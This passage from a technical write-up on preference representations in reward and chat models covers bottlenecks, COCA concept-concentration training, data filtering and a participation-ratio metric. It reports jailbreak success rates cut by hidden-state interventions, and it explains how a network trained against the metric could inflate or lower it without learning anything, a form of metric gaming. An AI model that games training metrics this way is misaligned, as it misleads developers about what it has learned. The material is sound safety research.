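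The lower score fits the expected loss of information, since training on safety data does little to preserve what a model needs to judge other kinds of response. But a missing autoencoder feature doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the first autoencoder may have represented it with one feature and the second with several. Fitting new probes after the bottleneck would test more directly whether the information is still there.

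A baseline could show in advance whether a bottleneck is risky. If accuracy on held-out pairs keeps rising as more directions become available, a narrow bottleneck will probably remove useful preferences. If one direction is enough in every context, a narrow bottleneck risks removing less, but that direction might still be a shortcut. Forcing chosen and rejected responses to have the same distribution of representations is even riskier. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) warns that this can collapse the scores of responses that differ in important ways. If the distributions matched exactly, the average difference vector would be zero and a linear head would have almost nothing to learn from.

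### Concentrating a concept on purpose

Concept-concentration training (COCA) aims to gather information about harmfulness into a linear subspace so that developers can erase it. It applies to chat models rather than reward models. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the COCA paper, used GPT-4o to rewrite the training responses. In the new responses, the model reasons about the request, lists the concepts in it, checks whether any are unsafe, and then answers or refuses. The team then used these data to train small interventions on the hidden states.

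One type of intervention lowered the average success rate of six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 44.9% to 10.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 16.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's performance on mathematics and coding hardly changed.

Concentration may not have caused the improvement. An existing method that also trains on written reasoning, but without COCA's list of concepts, reduced the success rates to 17.1% and 18.6% with the same intervention. Most of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before answering. The geometric evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots, with no count of directions or test of what remains after erasure.

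The theoretical argument is also weak. The team derives that, after training, the covariance between the hidden state and the harmfulness label lies along a single direction. As noted in the earlier discussion of erasure, this is true of any two-valued label, so it isn't evidence of concentration. The team also claims that removing all information about a concept must distort the hidden states at least as much as replacing every one with the same constant. A counterexample is a hidden state whose first entry records harmfulness and whose second records an unrelated topic. Replacing only the first entry with its average removes harmfulness and leaves the topic intact.

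A reward model could use the same idea by describing the flaws in a response before scoring it. The aim would be to concentrate each flaw in a few directions while keeping it separate from the preferences the model needs. A single measure of concentration wouldn't be enough to check whether this worked, so the baseline should include each flaw's direction and its cosine with each context's average preference direction.

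### Changing the data before training

Some shortcuts are visible in the comparisons before anyone trains on them. For example, *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ranks features inside a reward model by how much more active they are on chosen than on rejected responses.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* tests whether such differences, found by the method described earlier, predict the effects of training. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared the model's responses before and after. For groups of features across the dataset, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes. For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, they explained 58%. Inspecting Dolci also showed that it sometimes rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall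 after training.

The team describes four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Remove or downweight the comparisons, or the individual tokens, that teach it.
- Subtract a score for the trait from the reward.
- Steer the hidden states towards the trait during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn it.
- Ask for the trait in the training prompts and leave out the request when using the model.

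To test these methods, the team added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to 5% of the training prompts. Every method reduced the traits, but filtering tokens was less reliable for broad ones. For formatting such as bold type and tables, filtering tokens and adjusting the reward worked best. Targeting one kind of formatting also reduced the others, perhaps because the model represents them along shared directions or because they occur in the same responses.

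The expected effect on concentration depends on what the developer removes. Removing a preference that every context shares, such as one for bold type, should raise the participation ratio, while removing an unusual flaw that has its own direction in one context should lower it. If the developer plans to filter the data, they can check this before training by using the original model to compute difference vectors for the comparisons that remain. The ratios before and after filtering are comparable only if both datasets contain the same number of pairs, because sample size affects the ratio.

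### Why the metric should stay out of the loss

Once baseline measurements have shown a link between concentration and some outcome, a developer might want to add the participation ratio to the training loss. But the network could then change the ratio without changing how it scores responses.

Suppose four contexts have the same average difference vector, of length 1, along the scalar head. The participation ratio is 1. Now suppose the network also writes three times its score along a separate axis for each context, with all four axes at right angles to the head. Each average vector gains a component of length 3 along its context's axis, which raises the eigenvalues from 4, 0, 0 and 0 to 13, 9, 9 and 9. The participation ratio rises from 1 to 3.9, but every reward stays the same and the network has learned no new distinctions. The accuracy curve from the baseline report would reveal this,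 since one direction would still predict the verdicts as well as four.

Lowering the ratio is just as easy. A network that loses all preference information in three of four contexts has a ratio of 1. Training would probably produce subtler versions of both distortions, and any measures added to the loss could be distorted too.

Selecting models by the metric has a milder version of the same problem. If a developer trains 50 reward models and keeps the one with the most favourable ratio, part of that model's advantage will be luck. The developer should measure the chosen model again on new comparisons and judge it by its accuracy on new domains and by what people think of the responses it selects.
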